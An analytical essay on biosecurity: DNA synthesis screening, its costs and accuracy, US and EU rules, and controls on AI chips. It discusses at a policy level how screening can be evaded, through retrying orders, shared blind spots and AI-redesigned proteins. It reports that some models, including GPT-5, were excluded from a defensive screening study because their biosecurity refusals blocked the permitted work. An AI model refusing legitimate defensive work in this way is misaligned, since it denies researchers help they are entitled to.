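Raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the buyer's chances by only 5 percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers them by 12. The difference arises because buyers can retry. When few suppliers screen, a buyer blocked by one will probably succeed with the next order. The simple model has no sharp bend at 50–60%, but it supports IFP's view that later gains in coverage reduce the buyer's chances more than early ones. This is a good argument for compulsory screening, since voluntary schemes tend to deliver the early gains and then stall.

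At IFP's targets, a buyer succeeds 80% of the time if q, the chance that a blocked buyer is caught or gives up, is 10%. If q is 100%, the buyer still succeeds 28% of the time, because 28% of first orders never meet a check that works. Prompt reports to the police can stop later attempts, but not a first order that gets past screening.

The formula also assumes that buyers choose suppliers at random. If a quarter of them instead know of a supplier that doesn't screen, the overall chance of success at IFP's targets rises from 44% to 58%, so IFP is right to make ambiguity a target alongside coverage and effectiveness.

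Another simplification is that each check succeeds or fails independently. If suppliers all use the same list of dangerous sequences, they will tend to miss the same orders. Shared errors would help the defender here. With full coverage and independent errors, a screen that misses 10% of dangerous orders lets 18% of buyers succeed, because some get through on a second or third attempt. If the errors are identical everywhere, trying again doesn't help and the figure stays at 10%. The drawback is that everyone who happens on a shared weakness succeeds.

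### What deterrence adds, and how far the targets fall short

The model so far covers only people who have already decided to order. If a fraction d of would-be attackers never order, because they expect to be caught or because the police reach them first, the chance of success falls to (1 − d)S. Stopping half of them lowers that chance from 44% to 22%. Lowering it to 1%, with coverage and effectiveness at IFP's targets, would require deterrence and early police work to stop about 98% of would-be attackers before they ordered.

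Nobody knows the value of d, just as nobody knows how many would-be forgers the controls on printers have deterred. Deterrence probably rises with coverage, because a would-be attacker who expects most suppliers to screen has more to fear. That would make the later gains in coverage more valuable than they appear in the table. But deterrence works best on cautious or half-hearted people, so those who still place an order are likely to be more determined than average and less likely to give up after a supplier blocks them.

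Even on generous assumptions, meeting the targets would fall far short of near-perfect defence. If 44% of buyers eventually get past a system, it has only a 0.3% chance of stopping ten out of ten independent buyers. With full coverage and 99% effectiveness, the chance of stopping all ten is 82%, but the chance of stopping all of a hundred is about one in seven. For each buyer to fail 99.99% of the time, with full coverage and q still at 0.5, screening could miss no more than one dangerous order in 20,000. Coverage would also have to be almost complete. If one of the 200 gene-length suppliers didn't screen and the other 199 never made a mistake, a buyer choosing at random would still succeed about 1% of the time.

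IFP acknowledges that a small risk remains even at 80% or 90% coverage, and it wants further controls on AI models for biology, collections of live pathogens, contract research companies and automated laboratories. "Small" seems optimistic unless most of the reduction in risk comes from deterrence. However, a person who obtains the DNA still has to turn it into a working pathogen and spread it, and may well fail, so 44% is not the chance of an attack. IFP also sees screening mainly as a way to gain time while governments build up vaccines and other protection. Stopping half of all attempts for ten years could be very useful for that purpose, but it would be a poor permanent defence.

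### The American rules

American policy has moved slowly from recommending screening to requiring it. The Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010 and revised it in 2023. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how President Biden's executive order on AI then led to a screening requirement for federally funded research. The resulting framework was published in April 2024. It told funded institutions to buy only from suppliers that met a minimum standard, but it let suppliers attest to their own compliance.

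President Trump withdrew Biden's order and in May 2025 signed another, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that the new order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which includes an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens.

The replacement for the 2024 framework, NSTM-6, appeared on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, suppliers must send applicable orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers also have to confirm who their customers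 are, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework's threshold was 200 nucleotides and was due to fall to 50 in October 2026.

NSTM-6 is stronger than its predecessor mainly because someone other than the supplier will do the checking. The Nuclear Threat Initiative commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both screeners and suppliers. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to agencies such as the FBI. In the simple model, NIST's tests should raise e and the direct reports should raise q.

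The penalties fall on the institutions that receive the money. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government. The requirements will phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027, a year after the second stage of the 2024 framework would have begun.

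This design is weak because it regulates federally funded buyers, almost all of whom are honest. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy wherever they like, so a malicious buyer without a federal grant will face the new checks only if suppliers apply them to everyone. Many suppliers may do so, because running one system is simpler than running two. Wang reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes the policy will encourage this. But nothing requires suppliers to check everyone, and those with only private customers have little reason to take on the cost.

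NSTM-6 acknowledges part of this problem. Its preamble notes that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards, and its text says that officials should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders. NTI points out that there is no mechanism to enforce this. NIST's new duties also depend on available funding, and the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that NIST will get the money for work it must finish so quickly.

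NSTM-6 is also in some tension with IFP's strategy. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of Adherent Suppliers. Funded researchers need this list to know where they may buy. But IFP had advised against public lists of companies that screen, because its argument for partial coverage depends on keeping malicious buyers uncertain about which companies do. The list will do least harm if nearly every supplier is on it, which is another reason to prefer a rule for the whole market.

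### Bills before Congress

Two bills would create such a rule. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the bill would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests of the screening. H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill, followed on August 31. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

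Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis has unusually broad support. An open letter of June 2026, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) prints in full, asks Congress to require screening and record-keeping for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. IFP organised the letter with the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank. The foundation's page *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI as signatories, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

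The letter says that the evidence on present-day risk from AI is "genuinely mixed", but that AI may well erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. It also claims that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know their orders can be traced, which is plausible, but it offers no evidence for this. Several groups of signatories have something to gain. Under a screening law, manufacturers that already screen would no longer lose business to those that don't, and AI companies may welcome a safeguard that somebody else operates. They may still be right, but their agreement is better evidence that a law could pass than that it would work.

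The simple model stops at delivery of the DNA, but record-keeping could help after that. If investigators learn of a plot or a suspicious pattern of orders, good records may let them find the buyer before an attack. After an attack, records would help them identify the person responsible, and the prospect of being identified may deter some people.

### Rules elsewhere

American law can't reach IFP's 80% target by covering American suppliers alone. The United States and the European Union together have 36% of gene-length suppliers. If all of those screened with 90% effectiveness and nobody else did, a buyer would have an 81% chance of success under the formula. Adding every supplier in China would raise coverage to 69% and lower the buyer's chance to 55%. These figures are too pessimistic because some companies in other countries screen voluntarily and leading Chinese suppliers belong to the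 IGSC. Even so, the target depends on cooperation well beyond the United States and Europe, or on rules that apply across borders.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) hope that cross-border rules can reduce the risk. American customers buy around 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a strong reason to accept conditions on selling to them. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. For example, IFP reports that at least one supplier in Germany adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. But the suppliers filling half of global orders may not be half of all suppliers, and a company that never sells to Americans would feel no pressure to comply.

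The European Union may soon have the stricter law. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. Suppliers would have to report suspicious transactions, and member states would audit them according to risk. Fines could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. Unlike NSTM-6, it would bind suppliers regardless of who their customers are or who funds the research.

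The British government published detailed screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary. It listed compulsory screening as a priority in its 2025 biological security strategy. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would create offences for companies that fail to comply, and would let regulators write rules for sequences, customers and benchtop machines. The bill has stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which has little to do with screening.

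An international technical standard, ISO 20688-2, published in 2024, also sets requirements for screening gene-length orders. Countries are free to ignore it, but if the governments that decide to act all refer to it, a supplier that sells in many countries can work to one set of rules.

### Benchtop synthesizers

All of these controls work best when DNA comes from a company that can refuse an order. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer can make its own. Few laboratories have one so far, and today's machines can make only fairly short pieces, but IFP expects them to become more common and to produce longer sequences. Each machine is in effect another supplier, so a chokepoint that now has a few hundred suppliers could eventually have many thousands.

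NSTM-6 deals with this by requiring new benchtop synthesizers that funded researchers buy to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. The machines may work offline only within limits that NIST has verified. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of the machines. The EU's proposal would also require built-in screening.

Printers that recognise banknotes work in much the same way, but they can block copying for every user. Some scientists have good reasons to make parts of dangerous viruses, such as developing vaccines, so a synthesizer can't refuse every sequence of concern. It has to check who is using it and what they are allowed to make.

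The new rules don't apply to machines that laboratories already own. NSTM-6 encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but doesn't require them to, and Gronvall considers the older machines a continuing risk. IFP is surely right that it is far easier to build in controls now than to add them later to thousands of machines, and the number in use will only grow.

IFP also found that nobody in the world was working full-time on securing benchtop machines. Five months later, Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they could tell, this was still true. Writing for Sentinel Bio the day after NSTM-6 appeared, they welcomed it as a big step towards their targets. They also said that, because of technical advances in the previous six months, screening gene-length orders was no longer a sufficient safeguard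 by itself. Sentinel Bio now funds work on screening shorter pieces, and says it would give synthesis screening a lower priority if the technology advanced too far.

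## How cheaply can a dangerous DNA order be told from a harmless one?

The model of repeated orders used a single number, e, for effectiveness. In practice, effectiveness depends on how well a supplier can tell whether a sequence matches something known to be dangerous, whether it could do something dangerous even if it matches nothing on a list, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it.

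### Sequence, function and customer

Matching a sequence is cheap because software does it. A program compares the order with a database of genes from regulated pathogens and toxins, much as a plagiarism checker compares an essay with published text. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites British estimates that matching costs £0.10 per gene-length order, or £0.53 for an order that turns out to need a closer look.

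A match doesn't prove that an order is dangerous, because most genes in even a deadly bacterium have little to do with what makes it deadly. The danger depends on the sequence's function, meaning what it would do inside a living thing, and no program can reliably predict that. A gene usually carries the instructions for a protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Two very different chains can do the same job, and a small change to a chain can stop it working. Some functions also depend on other genes and on the organism being infected.

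Checking the customer has been the main expense. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds agreement among recent rules and guidelines that suppliers should verify every customer's identity, but need to check for a legitimate use only when an order contains a sequence of concern. That second check means searching for the customer's publications and patents, and perhaps asking for proof of a grant or a safety approval. In the British estimates, customer checks cost £73 per flagged order, about 140 times as much as the software check, or £0.95 when averaged over all gene-length orders. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) also describes screening tools as fairly cheap and human review as work for highly skilled staff. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that many respondents commenting on American guidance named the manual review of false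 alarms as the greatest cost of screening.

Much of this work is searching public records, which AI can do. Acelas and colleagues tested five language models, each with two sets of search tools, on profiles of 41 real researchers paired with simulated orders for sequences of concern. The models had to check where the customer worked, whether the institution did life sciences research, whether the email address belonged to the institution, and whether the customer or the institution was under sanctions. They also had to find earlier work related to the order. Two members of the team, who develop tools for such checks professionally, did the same searches by hand.

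The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly decided whether to flag a problem 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the two people. The cost per customer fell from $14.04 to $1.18, and the time from 15.6 minutes to 2.5. About 10 cents of the $1.18 went on the AI. The rest paid for roughly 1.2 minutes of a human reviewer's time, since a person still decided what to do with the order.

The study is good evidence that AI makes routine searches cheaper, but much weaker evidence on whether it would help to catch a malicious buyer. Every profile belonged to a real researcher with a public record, whereas many honest customers are students, technicians or employees of new companies who have little public record. Acelas and colleagues also point out that a sample of 41 could reliably reveal only differences of about 10 to 14 percentage points or more, and that their human screeners had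 no training for this task. In a separate test with one fabricated customer, all ten combinations of model and tools caught most of the warning signs, but the deception still fooled eight of them. Acelas and colleagues want people to keep making the final decision.

The saving also applies to only part of the cost, because the $14.04 covers work only up to the first decision on an order and leaves out any later correspondence with the customer. That omission may be one reason the figure is so far below £73. Acelas and colleagues had to exclude several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, because refusals on biosecurity grounds, meant to prevent misuse, often blocked this defensive work.

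### The base-rate problem

If one order in a million were dangerous, a supplier's software that flagged every dangerous order and 1% of harmless ones would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each true one. For true and false alarms to be equally common, it could flag only about one harmless order in a million.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, ran 500 harmless DNA fragments through six screening tools and got 33 false alarms in 3,000 results, or 1.1%. The British cost estimates would also fit a rate of this size, since the average cost would be £0.95 per order if about 1.3% of orders needed a £73 check and the rest needed none. The figure of one dangerous order in a million is only an assumption, and if the true figure is one in a hundred million, there are a million false alarms for each true one.

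The costs that Acelas and colleagues measured give a rough idea of what it takes to deal with 10,000 false alarms.

| | Staff time per alarm | Cost per alarm | Staff time for 10,000 alarms | Cost of 10,000 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 15.6 minutes | $14.04 | 2,600 hours | $140,400 |
| People with AI | 1.2 minutes | $1.18 | 200 hours | $11,800 |

Finding one dangerous order among a million costs $140,400, or 14 cents per order. With AI, it costs about 1 cent per order. Even at £73 per alarm, the cost is 73p per order. False alarms therefore don't make screening unaffordable, though they add to the free-rider problem.

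False alarms may do more damage to the reviewers' attention. Someone checking alarms by hand would work for more than a year and clear about 10,000 harmless orders before seeing a dangerous one. The crews at Minot stopped checking missiles properly after a similar run of uneventful checks. Laird and colleagues warn that false alarms tire screeners and could lead them to miss a real threat. AI shortens the wait for a dangerous order to about five weeks of work, but the reviewer then spends little more than a minute on each alarm.

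Reviewers also make mistakes in both directions. If they stop 90% of malicious customers and wrongly turn away 1% of legitimate ones, for every dangerous order they will refuse about 100 honest researchers and still have a 10% chance of shipping the dangerous DNA. Stricter review would reduce that 10% but turn away more honest researchers.

Better software can remove only some of the false alarms. When a vaccine developer orders part of a dangerous virus, the software correctly flags the sequence, and only a check on the customer can show that the order is harmless. Approving known customers in advance for particular sequences, and rechecking them from time to time, can reduce this work.

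Sorting banknotes by machine is easier than screening DNA orders because each note can be compared with a single known design. The base-rate problem still applies, since with 14 fakes per million notes, a machine that rejected 1% of genuine notes would reject about 700 of them for every fake. But a central bank can settle any doubtful case by examining the note more closely, whereas even the closest examination of a DNA sequence won't tell a supplier what the customer plans to do with it.

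### How accurate is sequence screening?

In the same test, Laird and colleagues also ran the six tools on 499 fragments from dangerous pathogens. Each tool caught at least 95% of these and classified at least 97% of all 999 fragments correctly. When any tool's result for a fragment differed from the official answer, usually only one did, and a majority vote of the six matched the official answer for every fragment.

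This suggests that a supplier could screen orders very well by running several tools together. But NIST deliberately chose clear-cut cases for this test, and tools may be more likely to make the same mistakes on difficult ones. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi note in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that the weaknesses researchers most often study tend to appear in several tools at once.

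NIST now tests suppliers as well as tools. Since August 2025 it has provided a monthly set of 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are known to be dangerous, 200 are known to be harmless and 600 aren't scored. By July 2026 the median supplier was catching 96.75% of the dangerous sequences, with an accuracy of 97.88%, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Those medians imply a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

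To pass the test, a supplier must catch more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and have an accuracy above 75%. Half of the scored sequences are dangerous, so a supplier could pass while flagging almost half of the harmless ones. This makes the test much stricter about misses than about false alarms. The even split also means that the accuracy figure doesn't carry over to real orders. If only one order in a million were dangerous, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9999% accurate.

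If a typical supplier's software catches 96.75% of dangerous orders and its staff then stop 90% of the customers behind them, its overall effectiveness is 87%, close to the 90% assumed in most of the earlier table. The 87% is rough because the 90% for staff is a guess about how well they would recognise malicious customers, and because NIST's test uses single sequences rather than whole orders. Many of the misses that Laird and colleagues found came from disagreements over whether a gene was dangerous, so tools may do better on the worst threats.

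Near-perfect screening would be very hard to demonstrate. By the 3/n rule, a supplier that caught all 200 dangerous sequences in a monthly test could still miss up to 1.5% of such sequences. Showing that it stops 99.99% of dangerous orders would take about 30,000 dangerous sequences without a miss, or 12.5 years of tests at 200 a month.

In 2025 NIST also placed real orders, for pieces of viral DNA that it needed for laboratory reference materials. Nine of the twelve orders led to some follow-up with NIST, and three went through without any. Suppliers may have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer, so these three orders were not necessarily failures. Still, suppliers handled similar requests quite differently. American guidelines have left suppliers to set their own criteria for filling an order, which *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* describes as a source of inconsistent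 decisions.

Tests on natural sequences do not measure how well screening detects proteins redesigned by AI. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI could redesign proteins of concern so that screening software did not reliably detect them, and revised software then did substantially better, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). A follow-up on four patched tools, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), found that two could robustly detect such proteins even from fragments of 50 nucleotides, and that upgrades improved the other two.

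The two studies show that developers can repair screening software quickly once somebody finds a weakness, and in this case researchers reported the weakness privately so that developers could respond. This is encouraging for the sixth condition, that the defender adapts faster than the attacker. But both studies used redesigned versions of known proteins, so they don't show how well screening would detect a protein with no close natural relative. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* warns that current software often misses such designs, and Horvitz considers new approaches urgent.

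It is also unclear how many of the redesigned proteins would work. NIST, Microsoft and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience made AI-designed versions of harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Software predicted that the new versions would have shapes similar to those of the originals, but they did not necessarily keep their function. NIST later measured more than 30,000 AI-designed enzymes and found that success varied between design models. A count of the designs that escape detection therefore probably overstates the present danger, but it would do so by less if design models improved.

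### Agreeing on what to flag

Nobody can measure how often a screening tool misses dangerous DNA without first deciding which sequences it should flag. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group of suppliers, tool developers, policymakers and scientists, is trying to agree on a definition. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the consortium assembled about 1.1 million sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, their harmless relatives, common laboratory organisms and engineered DNA. It then ran them through four screening tools and compared the results.

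The tools clearly classified 80.5% of the sequences as dangerous or harmless. Their results conflicted on only 4.4%, though that is still about 48,000 sequences. For most of the rest, there was too little evidence to decide. Agreement was much lower, at 52.8%, for sequences from the regulated pathogens and toxins themselves, mainly because biologists don't yet know what many of the genes do, particularly in fungi. Alexanian and colleagues also caution that the tools can agree and still be wrong.

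Members of the consortium then wrote rules for the disputed cases. Any member can propose a rule, which must cite scientific evidence and win broad agreement before a confirming vote. The group adopted 17 proposals in 11 months and published the first version of its standard in September 2025. The rules reduced the number of disputed sequences from regulated viruses by 44.3%, but the number in the whole collection by only 10.7%. The tool developers involved updated their software to follow the rules.

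The standard so far covers viruses that could cause a human pandemic, regulated toxins and some classes of gene that are safe to ignore. Its main gap is that it omits most of the dangerous bacteria and fungi. The consortium made these a priority for 2026, along with high-risk pathogens that are not yet on any regulatory list. The standard also does not specify which customers should be allowed to have a sequence of concern.

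*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) argues that governments can enforce a standard once there is agreement on which sequences a supplier must flag and which it can safely ignore, as long as the remaining sequences are openly marked as uncertain. This seems right, since a supplier can't fairly be punished for missing a sequence that experts dispute. Only approved organisations can access the collection of sequences, because it could be misused.

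NIST contributed to the existing international standards for synthetic DNA, and another standard, on sequence screening, is under consideration. NIST is also revising its test sequences, which are currently 200 nucleotides long, to match the new 50-nucleotide threshold.

### Screening by predicted function

A list of known dangers can't directly show whether an unfamiliar sequence would be harmful. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) calls for tools that predict what a protein would do and flag it if the predicted function is dangerous. This may be feasible even though a protein of only 75 amino acids has more possible sequences than the observable universe has atoms, because very few of those sequences would do anything useful. Perhaps fewer than one in 100 billion could do even a simple task such as binding to another molecule. Abel and colleagues argue that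 functional proteins are rare because they must satisfy physical and chemical constraints, and that AI models can learn the patterns those constraints produce.

Screening also only has to rule out a limited number of harmful functions, which takes less than a full account of what a protein does. For example, a small model could be trained to recognise one family of toxins and classify each protein as outside the family, probably in it, or uncertain. A person would review the order in the last two cases. Abel and colleagues would start with toxins because biologists understand them comparatively well, and leave functions that depend on complex interactions with the body until later.

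The base-rate problem returns if a supplier needs many such models. If it ran 100, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and independent errors, together they would flag 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, of harmless orders. Abel and colleagues recognise that using many separate models may scale poorly, and suggest combining predictions of several properties instead.

Abel and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows where these predictions fail. Most training and testing data comes from natural proteins or close variants, while AI can design proteins very different from either. Collecting better data is risky because a record of which changes leave a toxin working would help an attacker. They therefore want secure institutions to train the models and suppliers to use them without seeing the data.

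In an early experiment with limited data, *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) tested screening on toxins from ten groups of animals, each time leaving one group out of the reference list. Simple sequence matching could guarantee few misses only by flagging every harmless protein as well. When the screen also used the judgement of five language models and a measure of similarity between written descriptions, it missed no toxins in any of the ten groups and raised no false alarms in nine.

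The contrast with existing tools is probably smaller than this suggests, because Hasan deliberately used a basic form of matching. The better method also relied on accurate descriptions of each protein from a public database, which a supplier may not have for a real order. The sample had only 200 toxins, so the mathematical guarantee was far weaker than the observed result. It allowed an expected miss rate of 24% to 49%, depending on the group. Even if unfamiliar toxins were no different from familiar ones, guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1% would take at least 999 known toxins to set the threshold, about 18 times as many as Hasan had for that step.

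### Watermarks for designed proteins

Google DeepMind has tried to make some harmless designs easier to recognise. Its SynthID Bio, a proof of concept, hides a pattern in the amino acids of an AI-designed protein without impairing the protein's function. A supplier with the right key can check whether the pattern is present and whether it fits what the customer said about the order. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* explains that if only design tools with good safeguards add the watermark, finding it suggests that the sequence is probably safe. NTI adds that a watermark does not by itself prevent deliberate misuse.

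NTI compares this with the watermark in a banknote, but a missing watermark is almost no evidence against a DNA sequence. A banknote without one is suspect because a central bank issues every genuine note, whereas legitimate DNA has no single issuer and most harmless sequences will never carry a watermark. The most likely benefit is fewer false alarms. If half of the 10,000 harmless orders in the earlier example carried a trustworthy watermark, reviewers could set those aside and spend twice as long on each of the others.

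## Can controls on chips and AI models stop misuse?

DNA screening restricts access to the materials for an attack. Governments and AI companies could also keep dangerous AI models away from people who would misuse them. They could intervene when a model is trained, when it is run, or when someone sends it a request. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes months and a very large number of specialised chips. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips. Most people use frontier models by sending requests to a copy that the developer hosts, so the developer can refuse a request or a customer.

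Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it without a host, so once a developer has published the weights, controls on chips are the only ones left.

### Chips and uranium

Compute is the computing power that trains or runs AI models, and the chips that supply it. Sastry and colleagues argued for controlling it in 2024, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sums up their case in three properties. Compute is detectable, because big training runs need large buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because governments can license chip exports and refuse some buyers. It is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and the operations they perform. Training data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to see, withhold or count. Chip production is also concentrated. A few companies design nearly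 all advanced AI chips, one Taiwanese company makes most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

Controlling AI chips looks a lot like controlling nuclear material. No terrorist group could build an advanced chip factory, just as none could enrich uranium. Ansari describes proposals for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One difference is that companies buy millions of AI chips for ordinary work, while hardly any business needs highly enriched uranium.

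A more important difference is that uranium goes into the bomb, while chips only help to make the model. Setting off a bomb uses up its uranium, but a model is a file that doesn't wear out with use. Copying it takes almost no effort, and each copy works as well as the original. Police can seize stolen uranium, but nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

Controls on chips can delay the first dangerous model and limit who trains the next one, but they do little once someone has published a dangerous model. A developer that keeps its weights private can guard them at a few sites, somewhat as a state guards warheads. Unlike the theft of a warhead, though, a single theft of weights could supply any number of attackers, and the developer would still have the original.

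### How many chips get through

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is as much computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

The estimate is rough. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. The true total is twice what investigators have found if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and ten times as much if 90% does. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

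Most of the buyers are presumably companies that want to develop or sell AI, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many chips reach people planning attacks. It does show how much can get past a control when the goods are small, valuable and on general sale. Chips also pass through several companies before reaching their user, and each sale is another chance to divert them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces the controls, has so few resources that cracking down has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

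A leak of this size matters much less for training than for running a model. Frontier training needs a huge number of chips working together, and chips smuggled through scattered schemes are hard to assemble into one cluster. Running a model takes far fewer. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Three data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each would supply that, so 450,000 such chips could hold 150,000 copies. KIberblick calls the hardware requirement brutal, which is true for a hobbyist, but officials who have trouble finding hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips can't be expected to notice a group that obtains three.

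### Tracking chips after the sale

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied whether regulators could check where chips are after export. They compared in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and electronic methods of locating a chip. They judged each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one electronic method, ping-based verification, met all four criteria.

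Ping-based verification measures how long a signal takes to travel from a chip to a trusted server and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification. The team still sees serious limitations in pinging and wants physical inspections to supplement it.

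Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. Feldgoise also said that enforcement cannot prevent all smuggling and aims to disrupt large smuggling rings. That aim is sensible for slowing a rival country's AI industry, but a defensible domain requires much more.

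Other experts disagree about whether tracking is practical at all. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that checks based on signal delay seemed feasible and fairly inexpensive, and would need only new software. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale. CSET's more detailed analysis supports the view that occasional checks are practical. But the Tech Policy Press article also points out that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, a problem better technology wouldn't solve. A chip in a Singapore server might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

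The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of chip tracking compulsory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require high-performance AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, which could include periodic location checks. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Tavenner still described the bill as a proposal at the end of October 2026. Like the DNA bills, it will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by January 2027.

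On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule aimed at companies that use American chips remotely through data centres abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule adds restrictions on chips for data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters will have to check who owns or controls their customers. Exporters will also need licences to sell advanced chips to Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia, where the department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get licences.

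The rule shifts enforcement from where a chip is to who uses it. That is the right focus for preventing misuse, but it is harder to enforce because a data centre that rents out chips may know little about what its customers run on them. A DNA supplier, by contrast, can check the sequence a customer orders.

The United States has also relaxed its controls by deciding to let companies sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that this decision helps Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute in the short term and doesn't seem to be slowing China's effort to build its own chips. No government would sell highly enriched uranium to a rival for commercial reasons, so the nuclear comparison fails here as well. Chip controls serve several goals, including trade and competition with China, and stopping terrorists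 or criminals is not the main one.

### Could chips report on their own use?

Regulators would learn more from a chip that recorded its activity than from one that reported only its location. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that those most needed to verify a treaty are also the least developed. On-chip metering, which would count the operations a chip performs, has no working prototype. By one estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari warns that chip production may become less concentrated over much the same period.

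Until then, regulators depend on the figures developers report. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari notes that no independent technical system checks those reports. The threshold is also fixed, while the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months.

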